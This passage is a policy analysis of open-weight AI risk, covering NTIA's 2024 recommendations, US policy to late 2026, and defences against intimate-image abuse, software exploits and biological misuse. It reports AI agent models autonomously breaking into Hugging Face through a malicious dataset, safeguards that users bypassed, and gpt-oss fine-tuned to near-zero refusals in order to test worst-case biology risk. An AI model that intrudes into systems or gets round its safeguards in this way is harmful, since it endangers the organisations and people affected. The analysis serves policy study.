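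The general lag of 93 days between closed and open models leaves little time to monitor models and restrict them if needed. The executive order gave NTIA almost three times as long, 270 days, just to study the question. Officials would need to have their thresholds and legal powers ready before a closed model reached a threshold. They could gain some time by testing models before release, since Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If officials saw a model 30 days before its release, the current general lag would give them about four months instead of three.

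### The weapon matrix

In an appendix, NTIA illustrated the second and third steps with the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. Its matrix has two indicators: the expertise someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and the difficulty of getting the materials. In the version below, W means restricting weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. M means restricting specific materials. F means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models on sensitive data, such as biological or chemical data.

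| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | W, M or F | W, M or F | W, M or F | M or F |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | M |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | W | W | Nothing | Nothing |

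Suppose tests show that someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to make the weapon from lightly regulated materials, such as chemicals whose purchases suppliers must track. The responsible agency would then consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could do it, under the matrix the agency would take no action.

If models improve until an average person could make the weapon, even though buyers and sellers of the materials already need licences by law, the only option listed is to restrict models. NTIA did not explain this entry, but the likely reason is that licensing, the main downstream defence, is already in place and is no longer enough.

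The matrix partly avoids the problem of the rising baseline because its indicators are fixed levels. Ten small improvements would eventually move a model from the doctorate column to the master's column, even if none of them looked important alone. But NTIA did not use fixed levels consistently. Elsewhere it wrote that the government should consider intervening when marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits, a test that again measures risk against a rising baseline.

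The matrix also doesn't account for timing. Restricting weights can keep a capability from the public only while no open-weight model has it. After that, a restriction affects later models but leaves the existing one in circulation. Controls on materials still work against people who have already downloaded that model. An agency choosing between restricting weights (W) and controlling materials (M) would therefore need to know whether the model it had tested was closed or open.

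NTIA offered the matrix to show how officials might reach a decision, and did not propose its thresholds or responses as policy. It left those decisions to specialists in each agency. That was reasonable for an agency whose expertise is in telecommunications, but it meant that the 2024 recommendation set no actual thresholds.

### Evidence that may come too late

The main objection to monitoring is that proof of danger may come only after an irreversible release. NTIA conceded this, noting that most research examines models that are already public and reveals little about future ones, and that this might continue unless research and monitoring improved. It also admitted that the government was not yet equipped to track many of the risks or deal with them well.

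The lag between closed and open models answers part of the objection. If a closed model shows a dangerous capability first, officials have a warning before the capability becomes public, and they don't need to wait for someone to cause harm with an open model. This fails if a developer releases the weights of the first model with the capability, or if officials need longer than the lag to respond, which their lack of capacity makes more likely.

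Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made several of these points in April 2024 in his *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*. Like Seger and colleagues, he stressed that safeguards are easy to remove and that release is irreversible.

Fine-tuning can also add abilities. Withers argued that a state with a private collection of working cyberattacks could train a published model on them and make it more dangerous than it was at release. He wanted the government to check regularly whether adversaries held such data. The possibility of such training weakens any test that examines the model only as released, because testers may not have the data an attacker would use.

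Withers also warned that publishing American weights could weaken controls on chip exports, since Chinese laboratories could download models that they lacked the chips to train. He suggested that, while the American lead lasted, the government could encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones, rather than impose a general ban. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model now trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so on general capability this rule would allow stronger American releases than those available today.

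Raschka's figures show no steady widening of the lag between open and closed models, although Withers thought that rising costs, secrecy and scarce data might widen it. Llama 3.1, which Meta released a week before the NTIA report, was 71 days behind at launch, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Other major releases in between had longer lags, such as 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

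### US policy since 2025

US policy is now closest to NTIA's third option, promoting openness, with some monitoring. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind NTIA's recommendations. There was no rule on weights to repeal, because NTIA had only made recommendations. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, left the decision to release a model to its developer and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards. The plan also assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

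The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of the monitoring that remains. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test with the British government's AI Security Institute. The testers used a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

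This assessment is useful evidence for the first step of NTIA's cycle, but the weights of GLM-5.3 were already public, so it could warn defenders but could not help anyone keep the model from attackers. An American rule on publication would not have applied to the developer, Zhipu, because it is Chinese.

The government has moved towards testing closed models earlier. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an order of 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess leading models before release. The White House then drew up a voluntary framework for testing their cyber capabilities. The framework exempted open-weight models, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The government might still review an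 open-weight model later if its capabilities jumped, according to American press reports relayed in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

The framework follows half of NTIA's advice. Officials test closed models, which can give early warning of what open models will do, but they do not routinely test open-weight models before release, when a test would matter most. The White House had not published the framework by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it contains thresholds or planned responses. At the end of that month, the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies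 instead of regulating them.

Pressure for restrictions now comes mainly from concern about foreign models. In 2024 NTIA worried that rival countries would build on American weights, since many open American models were then better than most closed models made elsewhere. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. They wrote that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance.

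They also wrote in the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Epoch's figure of six to seven months is a little longer, but on either figure the government would have had only about half a year to prepare.

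The report makes 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. These proposals combine all three of NTIA's options, but the ban differs from the restrictions that NTIA considered. It would limit who may use a model based on its country of origin, and American developers could still publish their own weights. The ban could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk of hidden flaws in American systems, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same models.

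## How defences have performed on intimate images, software flaws and biological misuse

Criminals can already download capable open-weight models, so limiting misuse depends heavily on defences that work after release. By December 2026 those defences had been tested in practice, but much of the evidence comes from closed models and is only indirectly relevant to open release.

### Intimate images

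In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open image models as considerable, largely because users could bypass the models' safeguards. Closed models have since caused the same harm. In January 2026 users of the social network X had its built-in AI model, Grok, alter photographs of real women and children to show them nearly undressed. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature after protests from the public and regulators. Keeping a model closed therefore protects people only if its developer chooses to protect them. But xAI could change the service for every user at once, which nobody can do with downloaded weights.

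The main new American defence is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated images. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that do not comply.

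This is a downstream defence of the kind Meta and a16z wanted, and it applies however someone made the image. But the 48 hours start when the victim requests removal, so the victim first has to find the image. If someone generates 20 different pictures of a classmate and posts each on five sites, the classmate may have to find 100 files. The duty to look for identical copies does not help with new pictures, which the maker can produce in seconds.

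Removal also leaves a lot of the harm in place. People who saved the image still have it, and those who saw it at school or work will remember it. The act does not cover an image that its maker never publishes. A count of removed images would therefore be a poor measure of how well the law protects victims. Better measures would be how many people saw each image before the platform removed it and how often the image reappeared.

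### Software flaws

The 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, tested that assumption in October 2026. Security researchers had found the flaws with closed models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws allowed an attacker to run code on a web server without logging in.

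So defenders had better tools and used them, but word of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reports, including Amazon's finding of an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the PHP team released its patch at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. The security firm OffSeq recorded attacks on its decoy servers in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). The first request that resembled an attack arrived about 16 hours before the patch, and a second kind of attack began less than two and a half hours after it.

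Website operators reacted quickly. Kerner (2026) described mass patching worldwide in *PHP2Shell explained*, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks in the first days, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

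That is hard to settle, because an emergency that ends without disaster looks much the same whether the response prevented it or the danger was small. OffSeq saw attempts from only nine internet addresses, which suggests that few attackers were active early on, at least against its servers. OffSeq could not tell from its decoys whether an attack would have worked on a real website.

Older systems are a longer-lasting problem. The flaws affect PHP versions back to 5.4, which dates from 2012. According to OffSeq, the PHP team fixed the four newest branches, and source-code patches existed for three older ones. Users of the remaining versions, 5.4 to 7.3, have to upgrade. A PHP developer quoted by Tsai said patching or upgrading was the only mitigation.

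The PHP case is evidence about closed models, but it also suggests what open ones will be able to do. If open models continue to trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, people will be able to find flaws of similar difficulty by the middle of 2027 with a model that no developer monitors. Defenders have until then to find and fix as many of these flaws as they can, and operators also need to install the patches within that time.

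#### An attack by closed models

Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, suffered an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets, but saw no sign of tampering with the public models.

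The company's staff first asked leading closed models to help them work out what had happened, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. With it they analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

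At first Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged that two of its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been evaluating both models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Both were closed, and an open model helped to repair the damage.

This is the best documented case for the defensive value of open weights, and it weakens part of the argument for restriction. A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the attack, and it might have slowed the investigation. But GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse requests, and it would be just as likely to comply with an attacker's. Providers of closed models could solve much of the problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer safeguards, although some teams would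 still not want to send credentials to an outside firm. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for the infected computers. The model probably added little, because the commands mostly gathered files and system information, and a competent programmer could have written them in advance. The malware reached Qwen through an online service, whose operator can cut off abusers. An attacker could avoid being cut off by running the model on a private server.

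#### Removing flaws in advance

Defenders would do better to prevent flaws than to race attackers to patch them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude model had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of flaw, so attackers gain nothing by searching for it with a better model. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

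A proof covers only the property its authors chose to state, often with limits such as a maximum input size, and 123 libraries are a small part of the software in use. Still, this is the strongest support so far for the 2024 assumption about defenders, because it shows AI making a lasting defence easier to build.

### Biological misuse

In 2024, NTIA found that models gave no more help with weapons than the internet did. That finding no longer holds for work done at a computer, and the evidence is less clear for laboratory work.

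*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

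*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

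| Result of the laboratory trial | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completion rate assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Models could still help people in a laboratory, despite the trial's results. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates that would have produced about 31 completions with models and 14 without. They calculated that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The results fit a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of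 mid-2025.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was only part of what held the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience as a defence. However, the trial's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and both tasks would stop some people.

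#### What an open-weight model added

The laboratory trial used closed models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it gives a rough idea of how much an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards could help a novice. It cannot show marginal risk, because it did not compare open models with closed ones.

OpenAI made that comparison in August 2025, before it released its open-weight language model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model until its refusals of unsafe requests fell close to zero, without making it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser. Earlier tests had usually examined models only as developers released them.

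Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with one closed model and three open ones. The closed model was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. On four biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally more capable than the open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek. The researchers concluded that release posed "minimal marginal risk". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that even the altered model stayed below the company's "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

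The choice of baselines affects this conclusion in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to them. In the comparison with o3, they assumed that jailbreaking would give an attacker the closed model's full ability, so they understated what gpt-oss adds if safeguards stop some attackers. But o3 was not the highest baseline available, because OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent, a stronger closed system that it treated as having reached the High threshold.

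The open baseline has also risen since, so a result from August 2025 says little about the models people can download today.

Filtering the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss did not have a substantial effect on its performance in biology, which should worry those who hope to make open weights safe before release. OpenAI had removed dangerous material and roughly halved the amount of some biological data. Yet after gpt-oss was trained to stop refusing requests, it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

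#### Screening orders for DNA

If models do help novices, controls on materials become more important. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed some dangerous sequences that AI tools had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers to close much of the gap and, unlike the PHP team, kept the weakness confidential until a repair was available.

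The repaired software protects people only where suppliers use it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. At that time, no federal law required all suppliers to screen. The funding condition would cover universities, but a malicious buyer is unlikely to hold a federal grant and can look for a supplier that does not screen.

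### Speed, reversibility and cost

The three harms differ in how fast defenders can repair a weakness, what stays broken afterwards and who bears the cost.

| Harm | Speed of repair | What nobody can reverse | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 48 hours after a request, for each image | Copies that people saved; the victim's exposure | Victims, who have to search and report; platforms |
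| Software flaws | Days for an urgent patch; much longer for old systems | Theft of data before the patch | Software maintainers and everyone who runs the software |
| Biological misuse | Months for screening software; often years for a treatment | Deaths | DNA suppliers, health services and taxpayers |

Software comes closest to what Meta and a16z described, because one patch can protect millions of systems. Defenders have to deal with each intimate image separately, and the person already harmed has to do much of the work. In biology, suppliers and governments pay for defences long before any attack, and if the defences work, they may never know what their money achieved. Suppliers that screen carefully also have costs that careless competitors avoid, which is a good reason to make screening a legal duty.

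The developer who publishes the weights does not pay for the defence in any of the three cases. A developer can therefore decide that a release is worthwhile while other people bear much of the burden, even if the total harm is small.

### The case for resilience, and the reply

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, two of whom led the work on the marginal risk framework, now put these defences at the centre of their programme. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the abilities of models. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to reduce risk by means other than aligning models and preventing their spread. They call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, "the most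 neglected component today".

The record since 2024 gives the case for downstream defences a good deal of support. The PHP patches, the Hugging Face investigation and the repair of DNA screening all helped without any limit on model weights.

Supporters of restriction can answer that the researchers' premise that organisations change slowly also applies to defenders. Hospitals take months to install patches, and legislatures can take years to pass a screening law, while a small group of attackers can download a new model on the day of its release. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than its misuse. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

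On this view, developers have reason to hold back the most dangerous weights until defences exist, because resilience has been neglected. The argument is weak for images, because people already have capable models on their laptops. It is stronger for biology, where a failed defence could lead to deaths before anyone can improve it. Even for biology, a delay would help only if suppliers and health services used the time to prepare, and only until another developer published a comparable model.
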